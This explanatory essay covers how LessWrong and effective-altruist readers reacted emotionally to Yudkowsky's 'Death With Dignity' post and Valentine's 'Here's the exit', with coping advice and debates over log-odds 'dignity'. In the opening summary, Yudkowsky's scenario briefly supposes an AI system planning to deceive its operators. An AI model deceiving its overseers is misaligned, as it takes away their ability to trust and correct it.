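# Morale and mental health after Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity": the LessWrong and effective altruist responses, including Valentine's "Here's the exit"

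## What "Death With Dignity" said and how its readers reacted

On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong, the rationalist community's online forum, which he founded. He wrote that humanity was not going to make advanced AI safe in time, that everyone would probably die as a result, and that people working on the problem should aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. The post had an April Fools' tag. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the research organisation Yudkowsky co-founded. It works on alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or humanity want.

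Most of his readers already knew about the danger. Many of them belonged to LessWrong or to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of effort and has many members working on AI risk. They were used to exchanging estimates of P(doom), the probability that advanced AI ends in human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. One reader recalled worrying about AI since hearing Yudkowsky on a podcast in 2018, and said that the post had revived old fears without revealing any new danger. Yudkowsky and MIRI had also expressed pessimism before. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, had written in December 2020 that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had largely failed, and Yudkowsky had talked of "trying to die with more dignity" in a discussion that MIRI published in November 2021. But this time the message was in the headline and seemed to come from MIRI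 as a whole.

### The argument of the post

Yudkowsky began with a story about how the world might end. At best, Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, might enable someone at Google's laboratory DeepMind to warn that a new system could be planning to deceive its operators. Managers would ask what to do, but nobody would know how to build a system that wouldn't plan to deceive them. Competitors would be close behind, and the project would go ahead. If DeepMind and its rival Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

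Yudkowsky conceded that it is hard to stay motivated with prospects that bad, since doubling a negligible chance of survival leaves it negligible. He proposed that people change what they count as success. He defined dignity as the amount by which an action raises humanity's log odds of survival (the logarithm of the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving). The same work would still be useful, and only the goal people were emotionally invested in would change. He told people not to set their hearts on survival, which they probably could not have, and said they could earn dignity even in a world that was going to end.

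Yudkowsky called it ridiculous to read this as advice to give up, because giving up would not improve the odds, and he refused to pretend that he did not regret the death of his planet. He did say that he had fought hardest when the chance of survival looked closer to 50%, had burned himself out to some degree, and was now taking some time partly off.

Much of the post warns about what desperate people do, through questions from an imagined reader. The first temptation is to adopt a comfortable assumption and act as if a scheme will work, on the grounds that everyone dies anyway if it can't. Yudkowsky answered that people never do this only once. They meet another unpleasant fact, assume that one away too, and soon they are planning for a world that almost certainly isn't the real one. (Three independent assumptions, each with a one-in-five chance of being true, have a 0.8% chance of all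 being true.) He argued that any survivors would be people who had kept looking at the actual situation and could use unexpected good luck.

He also ruled out both lying to keep people calm and breaking ordinary moral rules for the sake of the world. He argued that such plans have bad effects their inventors overlook and would not save anyone. "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure," he wrote. He advised against wailing in the streets, saying it makes the belief look foolish, and said that readers who had to break down should do so in private or with a trusted friend.

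The imagined reader then asks whether it is wise to say all this aloud when it may drive some people to desperation. Yudkowsky replies that he had tried for a while to avoid panicking people, that it had not particularly worked, and that no plans remained for a panic to disrupt. He thought humanity came slightly closer to surviving if people could talk plainly, even though some listeners would react badly and do unhelpful things. He wrote mainly about what frightened people might do to everyone else's efforts, and much less about what the fear would be like for them. He was aware of that too, having remarked in an earlier dialogue on forecasting that estimating when human-level AI will arrive was, in his experience, "not great for one's mental health".

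### Whether it was a joke

The sixth and last imagined question is whether the post is an April Fools' joke. Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!" but then becomes evasive. He says that the post is a preview of what might need to be said later if matters get that desperate, that only the reader can decide which mental world to live in, and that the way to decide is to work out what is true. He introduced this passage as an easy line of retreat. He expected people who found the reassuring arguments persuasive to be happier and more productive if they went on believing them.

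Not everyone took the answer as a kindness. One commenter said they would count it as a lie if Yudkowsky really thought things were this desperate. Another defended it as a way out for people who needed to dismiss him for their psychological health. A third found it mean-spirited to blur sarcasm and sincerity in something so bleak when many readers treated Yudkowsky as an authority. That commenter had heard from three people who lost most of a day or more trying to stop thinking about the post. Several asked whether "death with dignity" was MIRI's policy.

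A colleague at MIRI eventually replied in a long comment that Yudkowsky and Soares had read and endorsed. The colleague wrote that only the title and the answer to question 6 were jokes. The rest honestly described Yudkowsky's views, with no more exaggeration than usual in his writing, and a frame of mind that he found motivating. The figure "0%" was a loose way of speaking. According to the colleague, MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, did not require its staff to think in terms of dignity, and would revise its pessimism if things improved. Most of its research leaders did think the chance of success was very low, but they were not unanimous. When the colleague had surveyed MIRI researchers a year earlier, the five who responded put the chance that AI would lead to disaster at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

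The colleague's statement made clear that the post was not just a joke, which was no comfort to anyone who had hoped it was, but it gave anyone who had feared that MIRI was closing reason to feel better. One commenter thanked the colleague and said that earlier public statements like this might have prevented a good deal of confusion. The commenter explained that Yudkowsky seemed to think nearly everyone else's approach to alignment would fail too, but had not said what those people should do instead, which left some of them feeling "hung out to dry".

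It remained unclear how serious the post was, even after the clarification. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022) gathered advice on coping because the post had prompted so much discussion. Its April 2023 edition, which also lists Valentine's "Here's the exit", still described the post as "partially in jest". MIRI later changed its strategy, though not to the one in the post's title. MIRI (2024) announced that it had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and would now prioritize public communication and policy, aiming for an international halt to the development of the most advanced AI.

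### What readers reported

The comments are the closest thing to a record of how the post affected people, but they come only from readers who chose to write. Indifferent readers had little reason to comment, and those who felt worst may not have wanted to do so in public. Votes are also a poor guide to readers' views. A newcomer who had clicked on the post because they recognised Yudkowsky's name asked why everyone there agreed that AI would wipe out humanity. Someone replied that they didn't, and that some members upvote whatever helps the conversation, whether or not they agree with it. Another commenter asked people to downvote less, for fear that readers would tailor their comments to avoid downvotes instead of writing candidly. The thread is good evidence that reactions differed widely, but not of how common each reaction was.

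The post upset some readers. One wrote that it had "literally brought me to tears" and asked how to deal with the idea that humanity is doomed, adding that other people seemed to cope just fine. The same commenter guessed that something like 10–40% of AI researchers were "hurt pretty badly" by facing these matters every day. People have repeated that figure more than they should, since the commenter also said they did not know much about researchers' states of mind. Another reader found the post extremely depressing and wondered whether to live for pleasure from then on.

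One commenter wrote that people can face reality without making themselves miserable, and should only try to feel terrible when it is useful. A reader replied that they could not turn the feeling on and off like that. The hero of the story had just announced that there was no hope, they said, and they were going drinking. A member of a climate protest group described the same trouble in that movement, where activists had become suicidally depressed and unable to act, which threatened the campaign. The group responded by treating mental health as a practical problem, with its own trainings and task forces, and the commenter reported that burnout had fallen.

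The post made other people feel better. "I actually feel calmer after reading this, thanks," one wrote. Another sent it to their elderly father, who knew nothing about AI risk. He replied that no one gets out alive and that they should pray, which somehow helped. One person wondered whether the demotivated readers others were worried about existed, since the post replaces a goal outside a person's control with one within it. The reader in tears shows that at least one did, though the calm others felt was presumably just as real.

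The best-known reply was an angry comment by AI_WAIFU, who answered with an expletive and said that aiming for dignity was, emotionally, "tantamount to giving up", whatever the best course of action might be. If humanity survived, AI_WAIFU did not want to look back on having made dignity the goal. AI_WAIFU also expected to fight less hard for survival with that goal, and thought the attitude would push people into useless gloom. The comment ends with a resolution to make a plan, put on some rousing music and get to work. AI_WAIFU objected to the framing but did not offer a lower estimate of the danger. Jeffrey Ladish, who wrote *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, one of several essays responding to Yudkowsky, also found the phrase demotivating and depressing.

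The post's effect on what people did next is harder to establish, and the reports conflict. One commenter, going by occasional conversations with newcomers, would not have been surprised if most of the people who took up alignment between April 2022 and April 2023 had done so mainly because of the post. Many of them had told this commenter that they had not realised how dire things looked, or had assumed that MIRI had the problem in hand. Another reader, in a well-paid job, said that the thought of dying soon, along with family and friends, made it seem more worthwhile to look for ways to prevent a catastrophe. But a final-year computer science student at MIT wrote that the post had single-handedly convinced two out of a group of three friends, the writer included, not to work on alignment. A reply pointed out that many people in the field thought Yudkowsky wildly overconfident. The first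 commenter's claim about a majority may be right, but it does not account for people the post deterred, whom the commenter would not have met by talking to newcomers. When a reader asked Yudkowsky for advice on entering the field so late, he answered that he had none at the moment.

Some readers also reacted with the desperation that Yudkowsky had warned against. In *Death and Desperation*, a community member worried that talk of dying with dignity was making vulnerable people feel threatened and without options, a state in which violence becomes more appealing. Nothing in the comment thread is that alarming, but some of the reasoning is similar. One commenter brought up last-ditch strategies that others had rejected as too risky, on the principle that a cornered rat should always fight. The exchange later included the claim that rule-breaking plans were worth adopting if they raised the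 odds of success by even one in a hundred thousand. Yudkowsky, whose post had argued at length that such plans backfire, told the commenter to exhale, step back, and not damage the reputations of people who were still gathering resources and watching for a stroke of luck.

In a comment on a later EA Forum piece by Soares, one reader wrote that the April post had almost single-handedly given them "pretty bad mental health issues" that lasted for months and had not entirely gone away. They believed it had done the same to many others. The word "dignity" now made them recoil as if from a hot stove. Apart from their own experience, they argued that people should aim at not dying, and that dignity was the wrong aim if it differed from that even slightly. They asked MIRI's writers to talk about improving the odds instead.

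A MIRI colleague of Soares and Yudkowsky apologised and said they disliked sharing ideas or framings that caused people such distress. The colleague suspected a conflict of needs, with some people finding a phrase motivating and others finding it crushing. They suggested that, if Soares and Yudkowsky wanted to keep the word, somebody should write instructions for a browser tool that replaces "dignity" with something more innocuous or silly. The reader acknowledged that the framing might be good overall and that they might just be unusual. The colleague replied that it suited some people but not others, and that many should not use it regularly in their own thinking.

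## Arguments about which attitude keeps people working

Yudkowsky's proposal assumes that people stop working towards a goal they expect to miss, however much they care about it. Another LessWrong member, summarising the post, saw three ways round this. People could change their psychology so that bad odds no longer discouraged them, but few manage it. They could change their beliefs by persuading themselves that something they do will probably work. Or they could change their goal, as Yudkowsky suggested. The member thought changing the goal did less damage than changing beliefs, because one false hope leads to other false beliefs, much as Yudkowsky had warned. Soldiers in a hopeless battle, for example, resolve to fight to the last breath rather than tell themselves that a miracle is coming.

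Log odds suit this purpose because they give credit for every improvement in humanity's chances, whereas survival itself is all or nothing. Doubling the odds of survival earns one bit of dignity. At a 1% chance of survival, doubling the odds from 1 to 99 to 2 to 99 raises the chance to about 2%. At 50%, doubling the odds from even to 2 to 1 raises it to about 67%. Both gains earn the same dignity, so a year's work can still make measurable progress when survival is very unlikely.

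A commenter on Ladish's essay thought the case for the dignity framing depended on whether people actually feel a difference between two plans that both seem to leave the chance of survival at 0%. People may still sense that one plan is worth three units of dignity and the other four, and so can pick the better one. The framing does not help a reader who has no such sense.

In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025), Ruby, who has helped to run LessWrong, recalled Yudkowsky claiming somewhere online that most people can't work hard on a plan unless they feel it has at least a 70% chance of success. Ruby offers no data for the figure. If it is roughly right, it explains the appeal of dignity, because people who share Yudkowsky's forecast can't feel that confident of saving the world but might well feel that confident of finishing research that helps a little.

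### Where log odds mislead

A commenter on the original post pointed out that log odds rank some gambles badly. Suppose one project has an even chance of leaving humanity with a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival, and another would leave it with a 0.5% chance. The first is better, because its average is 0.55%. But averaging the log odds of its two outcomes gives the score of a chance of about 0.32%, so a person who maximised dignity would choose the second and make extinction slightly more likely. They would also have a reason to stay ignorant, although the attitude is meant to keep people looking at reality. Finding out whether the true chance is 0.1% or 1% wouldn't change the danger, but it would lower their expected score from that of a 0.55% chance to that of a 0.32% chance.

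The reply compared dignity to a gambler's bankroll. A bet with a 51% chance of doubling all your money and a 49% chance of losing it pays off on average, but someone who takes it ten times has a 99.9% chance of ending up broke. If more bets are coming, it is better to stake a fraction of the money each time. Likewise, when the odds of survival are very low and there will be more chances to improve them, small gains in log odds are a sensible short-term target, though the long-term aim is still to raise the probability of survival.

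On this view, log odds are still a rule of thumb but aren't the real goal. That doesn't answer another commenter's concern about people who are unsure of Yudkowsky's forecast. If the true chance of survival might be either 1% or 50%, one bit adds about seventeen times as much to that chance in the hopeful case, so a sensible person would favour projects that help if things are better than they look, while someone counting bits would have no reason to. Counting dignity in bits therefore makes most sense for people who are already nearly certain of doom, a premise about AI that most of the field doesn't share.

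### Rival attitudes

For the sake of argument, Ladish accepted Yudkowsky's forecast and the aim of raising the log odds of survival. He thought their strategies were identical but objected to the name, because "dying with dignity" made him picture a terminally ill patient, peaceful and no longer fighting. He wrote that hope and long odds "aren't mutually exclusive" and preferred the phrase "play to your outs," from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is far behind gains little by limiting the damage, and should instead work out which unlikely draws (the "outs") would still win the game and play for one of those.

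Unlike card players, however, people working on AI don't know what is in their deck. One commenter on the essay advised anyone adopting the phrase to imagine somebody screaming this at them until they fully absorbed it. People who assume they have thought of every out may ruin a better one, or decide that only a drastic scheme is left. Another commenter doubted that the slogan would work for a crowd, since a hundred people playing to their own outs without shared leadership would often work against one another. Ladish answered that he knew of no outs himself, and that playing to them would often mean looking for them. He worried more about a shortage of people attempting plans than about dangerous plans, and mentioned a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail. His critic replied that doing huge damage is much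 easier than solving the problem, so a slogan could inspire most readers and still lead a few to do harm.

The critics worried that the phrase would make people's plans worse, which people can't judge by introspection the way they can tell whether a phrase depresses them. Ladish seems to have recognized the limits of his evidence. He was very confident that "dying with dignity" was bad for him, somewhat confident that his own phrase helped people like him, and not very confident that it should replace Yudkowsky's in general.

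Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout, denied that a bad forecast obliges anyone to feel bad. In a passage that Scammell and DivineMango quote, he granted that the expected future is horrible and asked what theorem about ideal agents implies that he "must be downtrodden and glum about it". He also argued that aiming for dignity would distort people's search for plans. If his mother were trapped in a vault, he would look for plans that got her out, and he thought this was different from looking for dignified plans. Ruby answers in a companion review, *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them* (2025), that the two searches differ only for people who are bad at making dignified plans. Ruby is right by Yudkowsky's definition, because a plan earns dignity only by making the rescue more likely. Turner may still be right that thinking in terms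 of dignity changes which plans people look for in practice.

Turner's point about moods is logically sound, since no probability entails a feeling, but it is much less useful as advice. The reader who went drinking after Yudkowsky's post, unable to turn the feeling on and off, needed something other than a logical argument. Ruby found the essay too much like a pep talk and wanted people to take time to absorb their estimates before resolving to fight.

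Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, had heard from people who were putting parts of their lives on hold because AI was an emergency. In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, Salamon (2022) compared this to borrowing from the future. Skipping sleep makes sense if a problem must be solved in the next five hours, but over a year it leaves a person able to do less. The right response also depends on whether people know what to do. Someone who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage can reasonably work long hours at a mind-numbing job. Someone with no reliable way to fix a problem should hold on to their general abilities, because they don't yet know which ones they will need.

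Salamon thought AI risk was a poorly understood emergency. She would not have been surprised if the most dangerous period came within a couple of years or after more than thirty, but she put more weight on how little anyone knew about creating safety, so a reader who expects a very short deadline can still accept most of her argument. She wanted people to keep their friendships, hobbies and hopes of having children, and to build skills and trust in one another. She had seen effective altruists burn themselves out on more or less random machine-learning internships, and she thought that trade made no sense.

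Her argument has the advantage that others can check parts of it. They can look to AI research to judge whether a plan is well understood, and to evidence about people in general to judge whether lost sleep does more harm than good over a year. She admitted that it was harder to justify her view that people who shelve their deepest personal goals damage their ability to care about anything. She based this view partly on her own experience and on watching others.

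Duncan Sabien and Gretta Duleba wrote companion essays about how to be okay. In *A Way To Be Okay*, Sabien first discusses the limits of control, arguing that the safe path people thought humanity was on never existed, so nobody should blame themselves for having left it. He adds that many people need the opposite lesson, because they underestimate how much they can choose. He then proposes that people define victory as having done their best with what they had. Extinction would still be a tragedy, but it "can't quite cut at the core of you", a line that Scammell and DivineMango quote. Duleba's *Another Way to Be Okay* relies more on presence and acceptance, and includes advice on grieving.

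Neither essay's advice depends on a particular P(doom), which makes it more robust than Yudkowsky's arithmetic. But a commenter on Sabien's essay felt that changing one's victory condition might be a form of self-deception. The same objection applies to dignity, which also lets people succeed at something after they have given up on their original goal. People who knowingly redefine success aren't deceived about the world, but they could gradually forget what they wanted in the first place. Ruby tried to avoid this by saying that the danger changes people's strategy but not their values. They can take satisfaction in living by those values whether or not the world is ending.

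One of Yudkowsky's co-workers replied to AI_WAIFU's angry comment by defending both sides, since people who adopt dignity risk losing motivation and those who refuse to hear of it risk losing sight of reality. The co-worker advised readers to try several attitudes and keep whichever worked, because each reader was the world's leading expert on themselves. This is probably the best advice for choosing a phrase to work by, but it is weaker as a guide to judgement, for the reason Ladish's critics gave. The example of the climate group that had reduced burnout with trainings and task forces suggests that people may be able to keep acting without optimism, whatever slogan they prefer, if those around them organise some support.

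### Living with the forecast for longer

Ruby had written *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* in April 2022, after Yudkowsky's post and two striking AI releases, Google's PaLM and OpenAI's DALL-E 2. He advised readers to think for themselves, be gentle with themselves, avoid acting rashly or alone, be patient about helping, and find what worked for them. In 2025 he still stood by this advice but didn't think it was a complete answer to the gravity of what he expected. He had become a parent, and put the chance of everyone dying at perhaps 90–95%. He compared the feeling to having a terminally ill relative, except that he and everyone he loved had the same illness.

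Ruby's slow guide draws on acceptance and commitment therapy, a form of psychotherapy that teaches people to make room for painful feelings. He accepts the feeling but not the situation that causes it. He thinks people may legitimately feel better by improving the situation, correcting a mistaken belief or remembering the good things that exist alongside the bad, but not by believing comforting falsehoods or arranging their lives to never think about the danger. He thinks they should then pursue whatever value is left, just as someone who lost $999,000 of a million in a fire wouldn't burn the last thousand.

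Ruby also disagrees with the log-odds view. He would have people work hardest when the odds are middling and their efforts can make a difference, and leave more time for family and hobbies when the odds are very low. One commenter said the guide would change substantially for someone with a much smaller P(doom). That is true of Ruby's balance between work and enjoyment, but his advice about painful feelings applies at any level of risk. Another commenter, who ranked doom third among things to care about, after job and family, thought Ruby's determination to keep looking at it resembled a compulsion. Ruby had conceded that he would probably look at it too much and get hurt a bit, but he thought almost everyone else looked far too little.

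In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, Yudkowsky (2025) described how he copes himself. He doubted that his answer would help anyone and gave it only because Raymond Arnold, another LessWrong writer, asked him to. As a fiction writer, he considers characters who go mad as the world ends a boring cliché, and his first method is to decline to become one. The second is to remember that the end of the world isn't about him. As a teenager he had tried to speed up the development of self-improving AI. He later reviewed the mistake and changed his thinking, but saw no reason to make his remorse the centre of the story.

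The third method is to decide to stay sane, and Yudkowsky expected almost nobody to recognise what he meant by it. He finds that his mind stores upcoming actions as something that feels like a prediction. If he is lying in bed, he can replace the image of staying there with an image of getting up, and a few seconds later he gets up. He treats the image as a plan he is editing, so he doesn't have to believe anything false about how likely he is to move. In the same way, he won't store the expectation that he will break down when the news gets worse. He is talking about drama and foolish behaviour, which he calls a "skill issue", meaning that people could in principle learn to avoid them. He doesn't claim that the method ends suffering, since touching a hot stove hurts whatever a person expects, and he accepts that some problems call for medication.

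Arnold said that the idea of choosing not to be melodramatic had helped him. Kaj Sotala, another commenter on the essay, thought it missed the harder problem, which is that people whose sense of meaning depends on leaving a mark on the world may have no idea what a sane response would be if the world won't survive. Someone answered that staying still and dying quietly is already better than going crazy, which is true but sets a low bar. A third commenter had been sleeping badly while reading a book about existential risk at bedtime, and hadn't connected the two until a girlfriend did. The commenter stopped reading it and slept fine. Nearly everyone in this discussion relies on introspection, but this commenter needed someone else to notice an ordinary cause.

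Two weeks later Parv Mahajan published *Turning 20 in the probable pre-apocalypse* (2025). Mahajan felt hopeless, because "my impact on risk almost certainly will round down to zero", but also rushed, because waiting might mean never having a chance to try. Many readers recognised the feeling. A 15-year-old reader, who wasn't sure of having a normal time at high school, wrote that people in their twenties and thirties were talking as if those ages were uncertain. Mahajan reported being happy most days, having a high threshold for burnout, and having planned what to give up if it came.

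Dignity was meant to solve this difficulty, and a commenter on Mahajan's post tried to solve it without changing the goal. The commenter wrote that nobody should expect to shift P(doom) by a whole percentage point, and that 0.01% or 0.0001% is a more reasonable target. With about eight billion people alive, even 0.0001% comes to 8,000 lives on average, so the impact only feels like zero. The commenter also argued that morale is a shared decision. If people like Mahajan despair, so will the few whose work might prove decisive, and nobody knows in advance who they are.

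Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on OpenAI's alignment team, told Mahajan that living into one's 30s and 40s was extremely likely and that even reaching 100 was probable. He then wrote *You will be OK* (2025) for a general audience of young readers. He argued that if there is some probability of doom that people can't control, they should concentrate on the remaining possibilities, just as Americans and Russians went about their lives under the threat of nuclear war and people wear seatbelts and then stop thinking about crashes. He thought governments and companies should still prepare for the worst, but that even people whose job is to reduce the risk, as his partly is, will do it better if they don't worry all the time.

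After complaints about the title, Barak added a note on 1 January 2026 that separated his prediction that AI would most likely improve most people's lives enormously from his working hypothesis that people should live day to day as if they will be okay, even though they may not be. The hypothesis doesn't depend on the prediction, but it does depend on P(doom) being well short of certainty, and Barak declined to debate P(doom). Suppose someone can have a pleasure worth 1 now, or give it up for one worth 3 in twenty years. If there is a 50% chance that nobody lives to enjoy the later one, waiting is worth 1.5 on average and makes sense. If the chance is 90%, waiting is worth only 0.3 and doesn't make sense. An earlier essay in Scammell and DivineMango's collection made a similar case for ordinary life plans by comparing a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe with the 1% lifetime chance of dying in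 a car crash. The compilers noted that its main argument required a near-term P(doom) below roughly 40%.

Zvi Mowshowitz went further in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, arguing that a normal life is worth living even for people who think doom is very likely and fairly soon. Ruby was less willing to set the subject aside. In a passage that had become popular in the community, C. S. Lewis hopes that people will be "doing sensible and human things" when the atomic bomb comes. Ruby liked that sentiment but objected that Lewis wrote as if nobody could do anything about the bomb, whereas ordinary citizens can at least lobby governments and companies over AI.

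The sharpest criticism of Barak's post came from a MIRI employee, who said young people were reacting to uncertainty more than to any forecast. They were choosing courses, careers and partners for the first time, and the experts they would normally trust disagreed wildly. Telling them the future was hard to predict only restated the problem. The critic also found it hard to take comfort from someone who was making a lot of money at a company building the technology they feared. Barak stood by his expectations but conceded that he had addressed only part of what worried people about AI, and maybe not the most important part.

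## Valentine's "Here's the exit" and the replies to it

Valentine, a LessWrong member who had worked at the Center for Applied Rationality, published "Here's the exit" on 21 November 2022. He told frightened readers that much of their fear came from an old pain of their own, and that thinking about AI kept them from feeling that pain. Most of the other people arguing about attitudes took the fear to be a response to AI and asked how to live with it. Valentine's post drew 180 comments.

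Valentine argued mainly from his own experience. In 2015 and 2016, at the worst of what he called his hell in rationalist circles, everything felt epic. Even how the Center dealt with garbage at its workshops seemed to bear on whether humanity would survive. At other times he collapsed, and wondered whether he mattered or whether everyone was doomed. He didn't know how to stop, and kept going until he broke down, with severe depression and a brush with suicide. By late 2022 he saw the talk of doom on LessWrong growing more frequent and darker. He thought Yudkowsky's April post had skilfully, though probably not deliberately, made the same experience more intense for everyone. He was writing for people who wanted to get out, and said he had no interest in debating AI strategy with the rest.

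### How the loop works

Valentine called the loop "the game". It starts with an inner pain that a person finds intolerable and habitually distracts themselves from. For clever people the distraction is often intense thinking, which takes their attention away from their bodies. The pain is still there, and whenever the person notices a flicker of it, they take it to be about something in the world, such as AI. The apparent threat sets off the fight-or-flight response, and that energy drives more thinking, which turns up more reasons to be afraid. Valentine thought the loop ran best when the problem always looked barely solvable and setbacks kept arriving. The same energy can also end in collapse, which is how he explained his own swings between thrill and despair.

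Valentine meant the comparison with addiction literally. Alcohol can numb a feeling of inadequacy without doing anything about it, so the drinker soon needs more. One commenter doubted this account and thought addiction was mostly habit, feedback and sometimes physical dependence. If the commenter is right, someone could ruminate about AI every night out of habit, with no hidden pain to find.

In Valentine's account, the loop also spreads from person to person, because frightened people set off a physical alarm in those around them, who then become more entangled themselves. He saw the same kind of process in the collapse that month of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange with close ties to effective altruism. He was tempted to describe the doomsday story as a meme that survives by frightening people, but he knew that many readers disliked talk of ideas as living things, so he offered the fight-or-flight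 account instead.

Valentine said repeatedly that he wasn't denying AI risk. The arguments about competition between companies, or about why a capable machine needn't share human goals, might be "perfectly correct". He complained that people caught in the loop also use these arguments to avoid a feeling, and can't tell from the inside which purpose the arguments are serving. That could be true whether the danger is large or small.

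### The test and the locked room

Valentine told readers that if their body's emergency systems are running in response to some problem, but their survival doesn't depend on what they do in the next few minutes, then "you are not perceiving reality accurately". He told people who were stressed about the end of the world that they were hallucinating, because someone reading about AI at a desk isn't being attacked, so their racing heart must be a reaction to something that isn't in the room.

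One alignment researcher worried instead about not freaking out enough. The researcher had tried visualising doom to check for self-deception, and had felt something closer to calm, meditative sadness than panic. Valentine explained that he wasn't targeting strong emotion as such, and that heart-wrenching grief concerned him far less than nervousness. Another commenter complained that the post itself hadn't drawn this distinction. The complaint is fair, since a grieving reader could easily have concluded that they were hallucinating too.

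A commenter proposed a counterexample to the test. You are locked in a room where you will die of thirst in a few days, and the door has a five-digit code. Trying all 100,000 codes at one a second would take just under 28 hours, and on average you'd get out in about 14. If you can last three days without water, you have about 44 hours to spare even in the worst case, so no particular minute decides whether you live. Yet you should obviously start now and keep going, so the situation is urgent even though it fails Valentine's condition.

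The reply was that the test concerns the body's response to an attacker with a spear, such as a pounding heart and sharpened senses, which is no use at a keypad. Opening the door takes resolute problem-solving, and panic makes that state harder to reach. This successfully defends the test as practical advice, but not the claim about perception. The prisoner's heart may be pounding precisely because they have understood their situation, even if the reaction doesn't help them escape.

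When someone told Valentine that the human emergency response is broken for threats that unfold over years, he answered that people can't use fight-or-flight to navigate a long emergency, except in the rare moments when seconds or minutes matter. He said that anyone who freaks out for longer either hasn't fully taken in the context or is projecting something of their own, and possibly both. Failing to take in the context is a much more ordinary fault than a buried trauma, and a reader can act on the advice without believing in the trauma.

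### Whether people have to get sober first

Valentine's remedy was to "land on Earth and get sober". When thoughts about AI come up, the person pauses, notices their feet and their breathing, stays with whatever they feel for a few seconds, and then carries on. Valentine said this is slow and has to be done kindly, because people who try to force it often go blank. He also expected something like withdrawal, since the pain gets sharper once the distraction stops. He pointed readers to free videos by Irene Lyon, who teaches an approach based on processing trauma, and offered to look for alternatives if hers didn't suit them.

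One reader thought a single link wasn't much of an exit, and compared it to texting an alcoholic friend the address of the Alcoholics Anonymous website. Another agreed with much of the post because they already used body-based methods and limited their work on existential risk to what they could sustain. But skimming the post made them feel awful and helpless, so they stopped reading. They thought the post repeated the message it was attacking, that readers can't trust themselves and must follow a rigid rule.

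The most contested part was Valentine's claim that people can't meaningfully help with AI until they are sober, and that trying before then makes things worse. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, agreed that decisions driven by deep fear often backfire, and said that paying attention to his body had helped him get over his annoyance while reading the post. But he rejected the all-or-nothing framing. He expected that people still partway through sorting out their emotions had done almost all the good and important work in history. He thought "heal your trauma first" resembled the belief that AI will go well only if somebody tracks every variable, because both put one concern above everything else. He still thought most rationalists would benefit from a push in Valentine's direction.

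Valentine replied that he had never meant people should deal with all their traumas first, only that they had to see through this one illusion. He agreed that they can do good work while gradually coming to terms with their emotions. But until they notice that an overwrought nervous system is producing the illusion, he said, they are much more likely to do harm than good. Ngo didn't accept that version either, and asked how seeing through the illusion related to healing. Valentine answered that for practical purposes they were the same thing, because seeing through it means feeling the pain and isn't an intellectual act. So he had conceded only that people may leave their other troubles for later, and they still have to face the particular pain that drives the illusion before they start work. The only alternative he allowed was learning to watch the loop running and reliably stop it from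 taking control, which he thought would be harder for most people.

He also called it almost a tautology that people inside an illusion can't consciously take part in reality. That would be true if the illusion covered everything they worked on, but someone whose terror goes back to childhood can still find a real flaw in a training method, and colleagues can check the flaw without knowing about the childhood. Ngo thought his own objection applied more to concrete research like this than to high-level strategy, and that rationalists spent far too much time on strategy. The distinction seems right, since a frightened strategist may wait years for any result that would correct them.

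A commenter added that trauma processing can turn into a loop just as easily. The thought "I'm traumatized and need to fix it" had paralysed the commenter and several friends in the past. Valentine accepted that this happens when people work on themselves in general, but thought this particular addiction "basically doesn't stand a chance" if people go after it. The only case he offered in support was his own.

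### Whose mind the post describes

Several readers didn't recognise themselves in the post. One offered a "negative data point", saying that their inner life wasn't like this, "not even a little", and that they still thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity. Another agreed, adding that they would much rather build new things than prevent disasters and were disappointed that the state of the world didn't allow it. They were told that the post wasn't written for them, and perhaps not for most people on the forum. A reader replied that they wished the post had made this clear sooner.

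Others objected to Valentine's account of their motives. One wrote that maybe they just cared about terrible things not happening to themselves and everyone else, with no game or addiction involved. Another wrote that they wanted to keep the people they loved from dying. Valentine's post does answer this objection, saying that a sincere wish to solve the problem can itself give rise to the loop, and then has no power to achieve anything. But if the theory fits sincere concern as well as insincere concern, these readers can't point to their motives to show that it doesn't apply to them.

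Many critics accused Valentine of the typical mind fallacy, which is assuming that other people's minds work like one's own. A narrower post would have avoided it. One commenter said the post would have been very valuable to them if it had said only that some people may feel strongly about AI because of pain that came from something else, and explained how to check for this. Instead, Valentine had written that anyone in terror of the end of the world must be living in an illusion, and that LessWrong as a whole wasn't really about AI risk.

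The longest critique came from a reviewer who was tired of people discovering a mistake they had made for years and then presuming that everyone else was making it. The reviewer compared this to being colour-blind and not realising that there are colours one can't see. They also went through the post line by line, pointing out what they saw as manipulation. In their reading, Valentine looks brave by opening with the statement that naming the game is rude, assumes that people are playing it by professing respect for those who want to continue, and implies that anyone who keeps listening will eventually agree by apologising in case a point was too opaque "just yet". The reviewer still thought the central message was good and that many people on LessWrong needed to hear that a false story may be giving them a sense of purpose while manipulating them through their panic, and that noticing this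 could free them to do something else. They agreed that the message needed some shock to get through, but judged that the post had lowered the quality of thinking on the site and that Valentine could have written it without the "poison".

At the time, Valentine was mostly unmoved. He agreed that pointing out the post's shortcomings was correct by LessWrong's standards, but said that for this piece he did not care. In his experience, careful caveats push people in this state back into the thinking they are trying to escape. One commenter objected that being less rigorous on purpose, to get a certain reaction, felt bad in a way that mere looseness didn't. Valentine denied doing this and compared his style to speaking Spanish to a Mexican shop assistant, but the commenter doubted that the comparison held. Another critic called the writing "gaslighty" and suggested opening with a statement of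 whom it was for. Valentine granted that such a statement might have helped other readers relax.

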